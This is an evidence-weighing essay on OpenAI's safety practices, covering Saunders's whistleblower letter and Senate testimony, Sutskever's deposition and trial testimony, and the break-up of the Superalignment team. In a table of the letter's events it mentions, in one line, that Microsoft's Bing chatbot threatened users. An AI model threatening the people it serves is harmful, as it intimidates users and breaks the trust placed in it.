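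Windows Central also writes that Saunders predicted a "Titanic disaster" involving large cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a stronger claim than he made to the Senate two months later, when he estimated at least a 10 percent chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years.

When Business Insider pointed out that Apollo had safety failures too, Saunders replied that no new technology comes with "zero risk" and that he wanted OpenAI to take "all possible reasonable steps." The standard is sensible, but OpenAI could say it already met it. The comparison is a vivid statement of his opinion, and it needs specific events to support it before it counts as evidence.

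In August, he listed such events in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). The letter, addressed to California's governor and legislative leaders, supported SB 1047. OpenAI opposed the bill, which would have protected whistleblowers and required AI developers to publish safety plans.

| Event in the letter | Was Saunders at OpenAI at the time? | How well it supports his case |
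|---|---|---|
| OpenAI made departing staff sign away the right to criticise it | He received the agreement when he left | Well; Vox published the documents |
| GPT-4 reached users in India too early, against OpenAI's safety procedures | Yes | Partly; Microsoft launched it |
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot, built on OpenAI technology, threatened users | Yes | Partly; it was Microsoft's product |
| OpenAI had a major security breach and other security problems | Yes, for the known breach | Fairly well; OpenAI acknowledges a breach |
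| OpenAI fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns | No | Weakly; OpenAI disputes the reason |
| Prominent safety researchers left, and Leike criticised the company | No, he had left before them | Well for the departures, less so for their causes |

Saunders and Kokotajlo linked most of these points to press reports, so the letter is mainly a collection of published stories endorsed by two insiders. They adopted Aschenbrenner's account of his firing, which happened after Saunders had left OpenAI.

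The GPT-4 release in India is the clearest breach of a safety rule on the list, but the list omits that Microsoft committed it. Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, later testified that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a deployment safety board to coordinate releases. Microsoft then gave GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without that board's approval. This is good evidence that the safety process was weak, but poorer evidence about OpenAI's own priorities, unless OpenAI knew and let it happen.

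Saunders and Kokotajlo accepted that none of these events had caused a catastrophe, but argued that this was only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system.

### The dispute over "Critical" models

In his August essay, Saunders describes the most specific event that he witnessed himself. In late 2023, OpenAI was discussing its Preparedness Framework, which graded models by how much they could help with threats such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The top grade, "Critical," would cover a model that could break into any software or carry out AI research entirely by itself.

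Saunders was disturbed that the first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a model it knew to be at this level. A senior executive he doesn't name asked, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing any model graded "High" or "Critical" unless it could first reduce the risk. OpenAI made that commitment, and he gives it some credit.

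Saunders remained uneasy because the chief executive would still decide whether a model was safe enough and could overrule the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. After the November 2023 board crisis, he no longer trusted that the old board could govern or that OpenAI's leaders were acting in good faith. He later also worried that OpenAI could fire a dissenting member of the advisory group and then use the exit agreement to keep that person quiet.

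This account is more useful than the Titanic comparison because Saunders took part in the discussion and OpenAI's early drafts could confirm it. It is also fairer to the company than most summaries of his views, since it shows staff objecting to a policy and getting it changed. Saunders writes that he had raised other ideas with people in power and felt ignored, but he doesn't say what those ideas were. He says many or all of the people who argued alongside him had left OpenAI by August 2024.

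### The Senate hearing

Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired the hearing on September 17, 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists it as a session of the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The other witnesses were Toner, Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Hendrix (2024) published their testimony in *Transcript*. All four testified under oath, which gave them good reason to be careful about facts but does little to make their forecasts or general judgements more reliable.

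### Could hundreds of engineers have taken GPT-4?

Saunders testified that there were "long periods of time" when vulnerabilities would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. When he read the statement aloud, he said "employees" instead of "engineers." OpenAI had about 770 employees, so hundreds would have been a large part of the staff.

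He counted himself among the people who could have done it, which suggests that he knew about the vulnerabilities firsthand. One researcher would find it harder to know how many others could have, and that number may be an estimate based on how many colleagues had similar access. He did not say what the vulnerabilities were, how long they lasted, whether he reported them or whether OpenAI had fixed them by the time he left. He also did not claim that anyone had stolen a model.

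When Blumenthal later asked whether AI companies' incentives favour safety, Saunders gave a reason for the lapses. He said OpenAI had a goal called "maintaining research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow researchers down or give them extra work. This sounds plausible, because strict access controls are a nuisance to anyone who works with a model every day.

Saunders's claim supports Aschenbrenner's general complaint about security, but Aschenbrenner's memo was about theft by foreign actors, whereas Saunders described what insiders could do. The hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal forum in 2023 did not reach the company's models. Given the weaknesses Saunders described, an outsider might have needed only one engineer's account, or one engineer willing to help, to reach the models.

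Security records from 2021 to early 2024, or another engineer who knew about the same vulnerabilities, could settle the matter. OpenAI had already rejected Aschenbrenner's description of its security, but it isn't known to have answered this more specific claim.

### Deployment before rigour

Saunders credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests for dangerous capabilities, but said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor." His essay suggests what he means by rigour, as it ranks grounds for believing a model is safe. A mathematical proof would be best, though he thinks it impossible for AI. Thorough tests that try but fail to bring out dangerous behaviour rank around the middle. It ranks lower if the model did behave dangerously and its developers patched that one behaviour without understanding it. "Vibes," the impression of people who have used the model a little and noticed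 nothing wrong, rank last.

Saunders told Blumenthal that OpenAI put deployment first. He said the company would often choose a release date and start promising it to customers before working out how much safety testing to do, and that office politics affected that decision.

Saunders did not name a release to which this happened. In three years at the company, he could easily have noticed how it set its dates, but he worked on research for future systems and did not say he had tested a product before launch. The best-known example came after he left. The Washington Post's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024) reports that employees had warned of rushed safety testing on the company's latest model. Toner raised similar concerns about GPT-4o at the hearing, noting that OpenAI launched it the day before a Google event. Both accounts support Saunders's description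 of the pattern, but neither shows what he saw before February 2024.

Senator Josh Hawley read out Altman's earlier testimony that OpenAI tests its systems extensively and consults outside experts before each release, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said it could be an accurate description, and that the real questions were how much testing is enough and who decides. Saunders's charge could therefore be true even if OpenAI did a lot of testing. Checking it would require finding out whether OpenAI set each release date before it planned the tests, and whether it dropped any tests to meet that date.

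OpenAI does not appear to have replied to Saunders on this point. Altman and Brockman had said in May that they might delay releases until models met their safety bar.

### Leaders who struggled for resources

Saunders told the senators that the Superalignment team no longer existed and that its leaders and many of its main researchers had left "after struggling to get the resources they needed." This is the first known sworn statement by a team member that the team was short of resources. He did not mention computing power or the 20 percent pledge, and he gave no amounts.

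Saunders could have known first-hand whether his own group of four got what it asked for, but he didn't say. He had left three months before Leike and Sutskever, so he must have learned about their final months from others. Leike had publicly complained about computing power, but Sutskever had given no such reason. Saunders used the word "after", which doesn't quite mean that the shortage caused anyone to resign.

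A lack of resources doesn't seem to have been Saunders's own main reason for leaving. His essay doesn't mention it among his reasons, which include the behaviour of OpenAI's leaders, the ideas they ignored and the board crisis. His sworn testimony supports the accounts of Leike and of Kahn's sources, but it adds no new facts about how much the team received, which only OpenAI's own figures could provide. Kwon had already told five senators in July that the company was keeping its pledge.

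Blumenthal then read out part of Leike's resignation thread and asked the witnesses whether they agreed. Saunders said that Leike had managed him for much of his time at OpenAI and that he respected Leike's judgement. He took Leike to mean that OpenAI was not ready for models that could help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out unprecedented cyberattacks.

Saunders said that to handle such models, OpenAI would have to prevent theft, solve jailbreaking, which still worked on every AI system, and find a way to control models smarter than the people supervising them. This is the fullest public explanation of Leike's list by anyone from the team. But Saunders said "I think" when he gave it, so it is his own interpretation of the thread, not a report of what Leike had told him.

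### AGI in as little as three years

Saunders called it "plausible" that someone could build AGI within three years, but acknowledged "significant gaps to close." His main example was OpenAI's o1 model, announced a few days earlier. He had trained for years as a teenager for an international computer science competition, and he told the senators that o1 had gone from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal, a better result than his own.

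Blumenthal ended the hearing by asking for predictions. Saunders gave "at least a 10% chance" that AI would become dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe within about three years. He thought it would probably take longer, but had not felt comfortable working for a company that wouldn't prepare for the possibility. This estimate of danger is a separate forecast from his written estimate about AGI.

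Saunders, whose three-year timeline runs to September 2027, said many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms. Toner gave a wider range, saying that many people at the leading companies expected AGI in 10 or 20 years and some in as little as one to three. OpenAI had no obvious reason to contradict Saunders on this point, since it had given the Superalignment team a four-year deadline on the grounds that superintelligence might come soon.

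### What the senators did not ask

Blumenthal was the only senator who questioned Saunders. He asked about whistleblowers, and Saunders described the exit agreement under oath and said OpenAI gave it to every departing employee. Saunders wanted the law to protect people who report serious risks even when no company has broken a law, and to give them a government contact who understands the technology. When Blumenthal asked whether regulation would hold back innovation, Saunders answered that a large AI disaster would harm innovation more, as Chernobyl had harmed nuclear power. He favoured testing models for dangerous abilities and adding requirements only once a model had those abilities.

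No senator asked Saunders when the security vulnerabilities existed, which releases OpenAI had rushed, or what his team had requested but not received. His claims were general, and his answers could have given investigators specifics to check.

### Since the hearing

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders also criticized Anthropic for persuading California's legislators to drop a proposed state body of AI experts from SB 1047. In a separate LessWrong post, William S wrote that he would trust Anthropic's governance more if it had salaried, full-time independent directors with no equity. His criticism of Anthropic makes it harder to dismiss his testimony as partisanship for a rival.

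In the essay he said he wanted to help government or civil society understand AI in his next job, rather than join another AI company. He later worked on METR's technical staff and has since left. In 2025 he and eleven other former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit. He has not publicly identified the vulnerabilities he described to the Senate.

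## Ilya Sutskever's silence and his later sworn testimony

Saunders told the Senate that the Superalignment team's leaders had left after struggling for resources. Ilya Sutskever, the more senior of its two leaders, isn't known to have said so. He left without a complaint and said very little about OpenAI until lawyers in Musk v. Altman questioned him under oath, first in a deposition on October 1, 2025 and then at the trial in Oakland on May 11, 2026. They asked mostly about Sam Altman, so he described the November 2023 board crisis in detail and hardly discussed the team. Many people have still taken his departure as evidence that OpenAI neglected safety.

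### The farewell and Safe Superintelligence

In his farewell post on May 14, 2024, Sutskever called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he trusted the leadership of Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, to make AGI safe and beneficial. Hetzner (2024) reproduces this passage in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, but exchange4media's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever moves on* (2024) ends the sentence about AGI before the names.

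The names matter because in 2023 Sutskever had told the board that Altman lied persistently, and had sent it a second memo criticizing Brockman. Either he had changed his mind about both men within six months or he was being polite. He didn't mention the Superalignment team or computing power in the post.

Altman was polite too, calling Sutskever "a dear friend" in a post quoted in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Metz, 2024). Two years later, a lawyer for OpenAI said in court that Sutskever had been estranged from Altman and Brockman since the board crisis, according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026).

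Sutskever had also written that he was leaving for a project "very personally meaningful" to him. On June 19 he announced that the project was Safe Superintelligence, a company he was founding with Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, who had worked at Apple. The founders said safe superintelligence would be their only product. They promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" and a business "insulated from short-term commercial pressures."

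The founders' promises are what one would expect from a new company trying to attract investors and researchers, though they can easily be read as a criticism of OpenAI too, especially a month after Leike's line about shiny products. Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches* (2024) quotes their plan to approach "safety and capabilities in tandem", which is close to the "harmony of safety and capabilities" that Altman and Brockman had called for in answer to Leike. The founders added that safety would always stay ahead, which was closer to Leike's position.

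### Six months away from the office

Sutskever kept the title of chief scientist from the board crisis until he resigned, apparently without doing the job. Shibu wrote in *OpenAI Chief Scientist and Cofounder Ilya Sutskever Leaves AI Giant* that reportedly nobody had seen him in the office since November. Moon (2024) wrote in *OpenAI’s chief scientist departs months after failed Altman ouster* that Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, had reportedly taken over his responsibilities. Pachocki formally succeeded him in May.

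Kahn's sources denied reports that Sutskever still co-led the Superalignment team remotely, and said he had no access to its work. Without that access, he could not have directed the team's research, even from home.

Sutskever apparently had no settled role at OpenAI in late November 2023. The company was "discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI," according to a blog post that Metz quotes. Metz attributes the post to Sutskever, but the word "he" suggests that someone else wrote it.

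Kahn's version is more likely. His sources knew how the team worked, and Sutskever had handed his other duties to a colleague, so he probably would not have kept leading the team. Reporters may have assumed he still led it because OpenAI had never announced otherwise.

If so, Sutskever had no direct knowledge of the team's last six months. But he was there from July to November 2023, and under oath he could have confirmed or denied a claim by one of Kahn's sources that the team was already short of compute then.

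### The deposition of October 2025

The deposition transcript that circulated online is incomplete. For example, it jumps from page 169 to page 300, so Sutskever may have said things about the team that outsiders haven't seen. The public pages are mainly about Altman's firing and Sutskever's financial interest in OpenAI.

Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked about a 52-page memo that Sutskever had sent to three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever said he had discussed Altman with them and that they, or D'Angelo alone, had then asked him for supporting screenshots. He had written on the memo's first page that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying" and pits executives against one another. He testified that he believed this at the time and thought the board should fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it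 would leak. He didn't send it to Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear".

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, questioned Sutskever about the memo, and his answers showed that much of the rest came from Murati too.

| Allegation in the memo | Sutskever's source | Did he check it? |
|---|---|---|
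| Altman had lost an earlier job, at the startup investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour | Murati, who had talked to Brad Lightcap | He didn't ask Lightcap |
| Altman lied to Murati about Jason Kwon's opinion on the deployment safety board | Murati | He didn't ask Kwon |
| Altman set Murati and Daniela Amodei against each other | Murati | The public pages don't cover this |
| Altman subtly retaliated after Murati gave him feedback | Murati | He didn't ask Diane Yoon, who had attended their meetings |
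| Altman told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own experience, at least in part | He had dealt with Altman himself |

Eddy asked Sutskever why he hadn't talked to the people named in the memo, and he answered that it hadn't occurred to him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to some of them, including Bob McGrew, but he didn't know whether the directors had done so.

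The allegation about the deployment safety board is the only one in the public pages that directly concerns a safety procedure. It involved GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of GPT-4. Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said that "back then, I thought I knew it," but he had known only what Murati told him.

Sutskever did not withdraw the accusation. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this." He still thought second-hand knowledge could be very useful as "an invitation for further investigation."

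This weakens the memo as evidence but doesn't show that it was wrong. Murati may have reported everything accurately, and screenshots are better evidence than gossip. But a director who heard the same story from Murati and Sutskever still had only Murati as a source. Eddy was also working for OpenAI and presumably picked the passages that would make the memo look careless, so the remaining pages may be better supported.

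Sutskever relied on Murati for evidence in his memo and recommended McGrew as a witness. But Kahn's sources said that Murati took part in refusing the Superalignment team's requests for compute and that McGrew delivered the refusals. Sutskever might not have known about the refusals, or might have thought them minor beside Altman's conduct. Either way, it seems unlikely that compute was one of his main complaints in the memo.

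In another passage, Sutskever said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will, with few exceptions, be "very good with the way of power." He compared choosing that person to choosing between politicians, and thought it very hard for a saint to get that far. He may have come to expect that any replacement for Altman would be much the same, which might explain how he could distrust Altman in 2023 and endorse his leadership in 2024.

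When Molo also asked why he had left OpenAI, Sutskever said he had "a big new vision" that "felt more suitable for a new company." He described the purpose of Safe Superintelligence as doing "a new and different kind of research" and did not mention safety. He never said what the vision was or why OpenAI didn't suit it, so his answer explains very little, though CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* called it "understated but telling."

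### The trial testimony of May 2026

Sutskever was on the stand for about an hour. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had spent about a year collecting evidence against Altman for the board. It also reported the weaker claim that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, which fits his deposition better. In the deposition, he said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but that "planning" was the wrong word, because for most of that time too many directors were friendly with Altman. The directors asked for screenshots after he had started discussing Altman with them.

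Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that in the memo Sutskever also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence." This is the clearest link between his complaints and safety. He testified more broadly that a company whose executives lack correct information can't reach "any grand goal." In his account, dishonest leadership would endanger safety along with OpenAI's other goals.

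Other accounts of the firing have the same emphasis. Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*, summarised Sutskever's reasons as Altman's truthfulness and management style. Fortune (2026) reported Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause", in which she spoke of Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to the board's oversight.

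Sutskever also described the Superalignment team's job as making "unbelievably powerful AI" controlled and safe. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said the team was doing "the most important work for the long term." AI News also reports the remark but puts only "for the long term" in quotation marks.

His praise isn't surprising, since he had founded the team with Leike, but it shows that OpenAI's former chief scientist did not think the team had been a mistake or its research a dead end. It doesn't show how OpenAI treated the team, since the company could have agreed with him and still given the chips to projects that mattered more in the short term. The press accounts of his testimony don't mention the 20 percent pledge or any refused request.

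Sutskever helped both sides in the lawsuit. He supported Musk's argument that Altman was the wrong person to lead an AGI company, but also OpenAI's position that Musk had never negotiated any special promises when he funded the nonprofit. He said OpenAI had needed far more money than donations could provide, and that becoming a for-profit was the consensus solution. He criticised how Altman ran OpenAI but was loyal to the company he had helped to build. He said he had supported Altman's return because he didn't want OpenAI destroyed and "I felt like I put my life into it".

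### A stake of seven billion dollars

Sutskever testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion in November 2025. That made him one of the company's largest individual shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). At his deposition, he had thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, because he didn't know who else would be.

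Sutskever's stake in OpenAI would lose about $70 million for every one percent that the company's value fell. Musk's lawyers asked to treat him as a hostile witness because of the stake. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused, but gave both sides extra leeway in questioning him because of what she called his "unique position."

Sutskever's stake in OpenAI gave him a financial reason not to speak against Altman, so readers should be more confident in what he did say against him and less confident in any inference from what he left out. But he also has an interest in people thinking OpenAI is careless, because that would benefit his new company, Safe Superintelligence, which was founded on safety. Investors had valued it at $32 billion by the time of the trial, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. It isn't clear which interest is larger, because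 he hasn't said how much of the new company he owns.

### Did he leave over safety?

In May 2024, Lawfare wrote of the departures that the best explanation "would seem" to be that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. Lawfare supported this with Leike's thread and a statement by Kokotajlo, and had no comparable statement from Sutskever. To apply the same explanation to him, one has to accept four things:

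1. He cared a great deal about the safety of advanced AI.
2. He had concluded that OpenAI's leaders were neglecting it.
3. He left for that reason.
4. He would have said so if nothing had stopped him.

There is little reason to doubt that Sutskever cared about safety. He co-led the Superalignment team, called its work the most important for the long term, and named his next company, Safe Superintelligence, after its goal.

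It is less clear what he thought OpenAI was doing wrong. Daily Maverick (2024) reported that he had clashed with Altman over how fast to develop AI, and Moon cites a report in The Information that he thought the company was moving too quickly. But Karen Hao interviewed people at OpenAI for The Atlantic, and in the passage that Slashdot quotes, her sources said Sutskever thought Altman's behaviour was slowing research and eroding any chance of sound decisions on safety. He could have held both views if he thought OpenAI was releasing products too fast and making too little progress on the research needed for AGI, in which case he did not simply want the company to slow down.

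Hao also quotes Sutskever as saying in 2023 that Altman shouldn't have the "finger on the button for AGI", a remark that Fortune (2025) repeats. The remark is good evidence that Sutskever thought Altman's character was a safety problem. Geoffrey Hinton, his former collaborator, gave a simpler explanation. He told Bloomberg that people like Sutskever wanted significant resources for safety and people like Altman didn't. Hinton knows Sutskever well but didn't work at OpenAI, and Sutskever never described the split this way in his reported testimony.

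The claim that he left over safety is the weakest part of the argument. He testified under oath that his distrust of Altman went back to at least late 2022, yet he stayed until May 2024. He also passed up a chance to put safety before the company's survival. At a meeting after the firing, the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and Toner replied that letting this happen could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that his own answer then was "definitely" no. He was also "very unhappy" about a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, which would have taken over its leadership. He evidently didn't think that OpenAI under Altman was worse than no OpenAI at all, though none of this shows that he was indifferent to safety.

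Sutskever may even have considered going back. Windows Central, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that after he resigned, Brockman and Murati visited him at home with letters from colleagues urging him to return, and Altman visited too. Sutskever seemed open to returning, but Brockman then withdrew the offer, saying it was difficult to find him a suitable position. If this account is right, his reason for leaving was not a belief that nobody who cared about safety could work at OpenAI. It also suggests that the big new vision had not yet ruled out a return.

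Leike resigned a few hours after Sutskever. Sutskever's exit may have been what finally led Leike to resign, but that would not explain why Sutskever left. Many people nonetheless took the timing as a sign that the two had the same reason.

Other explanations need fewer assumptions. Sutskever had failed to remove the chief executive, had lost his board seat, and had seen Pachocki take over his work. According to the memo, Altman had set Pachocki against him. The San Juan Daily Star reported in November 2023 that Sutskever objected to his diminished role at OpenAI, so the trouble over his position predated the crisis. The new research idea he cited under oath and the loss of his old job would be enough to explain why he started a company, whatever he thought about safety.

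The new idea could itself have been about safety. If he had found a way to build safe superintelligence that OpenAI wouldn't fund, he would in one sense have left over safety. But that would be a disagreement about research, and people who cite his departure usually mean that he left because he saw something alarming, which he has never said.

### What his silence is worth

Moon wrote that his absence from the office fed speculation about what he knew of OpenAI's safety. Some people concluded that it must have been too serious to discuss, while others thought he would have spoken up if anything had been wrong. Both assume that his silence tells us something, which it does only if he was more likely to stay silent in one case than in the other:

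new odds = old odds × (chance of silence if he left over safety) / (chance of silence if he left for another reason)

Suppose that he would have kept quiet 80 percent of the time if he had left over safety and 90 percent of the time if he hadn't. Someone who started out at even odds should then move from 50 percent to about 47. The numbers are only an illustration, but both chances were probably high, because he had several reasons to keep quiet in either case:

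- According to Piper, he had a mutual non-disparagement clause, which the release of May 2024 left in place.
- Like other former staff, he owed OpenAI confidentiality.
- He held billions of dollars of its equity.
- He was raising money for a new company and had nothing to gain from a public fight.
- He had already seen one attack on Altman nearly destroy OpenAI, and said he regretted his part in it.

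A non-disparagement clause doesn't normally excuse a witness from answering truthfully in court, so it can't easily explain why Sutskever didn't mention safety in his answer to Molo. That answer is therefore better evidence of why he left than his two years of silence, and it counts somewhat against the idea that he left in protest. But it was a single sentence from a man with a large stake in the defendant, and the word "ultimately" leaves room for other causes. Molo didn't ask about other causes, and his next question was about Sutskever's equity.

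## The end of the team, as told by OpenAI and by other staff

OpenAI shut down the Superalignment team in the same week that Sutskever and Leike resigned. On May 17, 2024, it told Bloomberg News that it was integrating the team's members more deeply across its research efforts, rather than keeping them as a separate group, to help the company meet its safety goals. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) calls this "effectively" dissolving the team. That seems fair, since the researchers still worked at OpenAI but no longer had a team or leaders of their own.

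Bloomberg presented the closure as a result of the two leaders' departure. But according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said the change had begun "weeks ago," which would be before either man resigned. If so, OpenAI was already breaking up the team while Leike still led it, and this may have contributed to his decision to leave. He may also have already been planning to leave and handing over his work. Or OpenAI may have given a slightly earlier date to make the closure look planned. Neither Leike's thread nor Altman and Brockman's reply to it mentions a merger, so the order of events is still unclear.

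OpenAI cofounder John Schulman took over the alignment work. He had co-led the post-training team, which refined models for ChatGPT and for outside developers. The Decoder reported that he was set to take Leike's position, and Futurism's *New (Old) Team* describes him as moving up from aligning products to the company's top safety job. In July 2023 OpenAI had deliberately separated superintelligence research from the safety of its current products. Schulman was now responsible for both, and his experience was mostly with the products. He did take AGI seriously, though, and said on a podcast around that time that it could arrive within two to three years.

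OpenAI also gave Schulman a seat on its new safety and security committee, which was to make recommendations on critical safety decisions for all the company's projects. The committee reported to the board, but half of the board's eight members sat on it and so helped write the advice they received. One of them was Altman, the chief executive whose decisions the advice concerned. OpenAI partly fixed this in September 2024, when Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had just joined the board, became committee chair.

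### A separate team or safety researchers everywhere?

OpenAI argued only briefly for the merger, but other people made the case more fully. Several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake from the start, partly because separation can create an "us-versus-them dynamic." There were signs of this at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner says a company lawyer asked whether the team was loyal, and Joshua Achiam had warned that product teams might stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings.

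A second argument comes from the research. Goldman (2024) notes in *Exodus at OpenAI* that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's models came from people who were thinking about AGI. RLHF, which Leike had worked on before joining OpenAI, is the obvious example. Researchers who work alongside the people training the newest models can test their ideas on those models sooner, and their colleagues are more likely to use the results.

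The critics' main objection, as Axios summarises it, was that the surest way to get safety researchers enough resources and influence over decisions is to give them a team of their own. Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across other teams, and defended this in much the same way as OpenAI.

OpenAI's experience doesn't fit the critics' argument very well. The company had a dedicated team co-led by its chief scientist and had publicly promised it computing power, but according to Kahn's sources the team still didn't get the chips. A separate team protects safety research only if other executives can't refuse or postpone its budget. Merging the team doesn't solve this problem either, because an alignment researcher in a larger group has to compete for chips with closer colleagues and may no longer have a manager whose main job is to argue for alignment.

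The merger also made the work harder to check. While the team existed, an outsider could ask how many people it had, who led it and how much of the promised 20 percent it had received. After OpenAI dispersed its members, only the company could say who was still working on superintelligence. The Information worried that the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman, but argued that the reorganisation might still be a good idea.

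### Schulman's statement

On August 5, 2024, less than three months after the team closed, Schulman announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, where Leike already worked. He said he wanted to focus more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI. He wrote that its leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area" and that his decision was a personal one.

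Schulman's statement is the best evidence against the critics from anyone who worked on alignment at OpenAI. He had taken over Leike's responsibilities, so he knew how the leadership treated alignment research that summer. He was leaving, so he had less reason than a current employee to please Altman. Exit agreements can stop people from criticising a company but don't normally make them praise it, and he could have just explained what he wanted to do next.

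His statement contradicts Leike less directly than it seems to. Leike was describing the months before May, when Schulman was working on ChatGPT, and OpenAI may well have become more generous after Leike's thread and Kahn's report embarrassed it. Schulman also wrote of alignment research in general, which includes the work on current models that he had been doing for years. His remark could be true even if OpenAI spent freely on aligning its products and much less on aligning superintelligence.

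Schulman also had a reason to be diplomatic. He was a cofounder leaving for OpenAI's main competitor, three months after Leike, who had since gone there too, accused OpenAI of neglecting safety. He would have known that people would connect his departure to the same complaint, and he may have wanted to spare his old colleagues more bad headlines. He also wrote that at Anthropic he could work "alongside people deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in," which could be taken as a hint that OpenAI no longer had enough such people. Leike replied that he was "very excited to be working together again," according to NBC DFW.

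Schulman's next move makes it less likely that he was hiding a grievance. He left Anthropic after about five months. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, reports that he then joined the new company of Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Kahn's sources had named her among the executives who refused the Superalignment team's requests for compute. If Schulman thought she had deprived alignment research of resources, he would probably not have gone to work for her.

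OpenAI could also cite the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the November 2023 board crisis and found, according to NBC DFW, that the board had not been concerned about product safety when it fired Altman. Helen Toner testified to much the same at the trial in 2026, saying ChatGPT's safety had not been the directors' main worry. This weakens the popular story that the board fired Altman over a dangerous product, but it has little bearing on the Superalignment team, which didn't work on products.

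### Who else left, and who stayed

Three weeks after Schulman's announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 16 of the roughly 30 staff who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. He described a slow and steady exodus during 2024. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," he said. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

Kokotajlo had left in April, so he was counting from outside, though he still had friends working on AGI safety at the company. His figure is plausible. Goldman names ten people who had left: Sutskever, Leike, Schulman, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Adding Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe and Kokotajlo himself makes 14, the difference between 30 and 16. The match may be a coincidence, because Goldman doesn't say whom Kokotajlo counted, and someone else might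 include Izmailov or leave out Schulman.

The estimate covers AGI safety staff in general, including people like Kokotajlo who were never on the Superalignment team. Losing nearly half of a group within a year is a lot, but Kokotajlo didn't say how many people had left OpenAI's other research groups over the same period, or whether the company had hired replacements.

OpenAI didn't respond before Goldman's article appeared. The next day a spokesperson said the company was "proud of our track record" on safe and capable systems and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. OpenAI had said nearly the same thing in June about the Right to Warn letter. The spokesperson didn't mention the article's estimate, though OpenAI could have corrected it by giving its own figure.

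Kokotajlo's explanation for the departures is less well supported than his count of them. He said he couldn't speak for everyone, but suspected that the others shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. His claim about publishing has some support. When Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left that October, Fortune (2024) wrote that he was not the first person there to have problems over research he wanted to publish.

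Most of the others on Goldman's list have made no widely known complaint. Burns was the first author of the weak-to-strong paper, and Kirchner and Wu were among his coauthors. At least seven of its twelve authors, including these three, had left OpenAI by late August 2024. Of the seven, only Leike and Aschenbrenner had publicly criticised the company by then.

Burns and Kirchner have not said publicly that OpenAI neglected their work. Their silence is slightly more informative than silence was before May 23, when OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It is still weak evidence, because they owed OpenAI confidentiality and researchers who want to keep working in a small field often avoid attacking a former employer. They may also have left simply because their team and both its leaders had gone.

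Wu and Markov both joined the brief that twelve former employees filed in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and Markov also submitted his declaration against Altman. The brief was about whether OpenAI's nonprofit should keep control of the company, so it isn't evidence that either of them left because the Superalignment team lacked resources.

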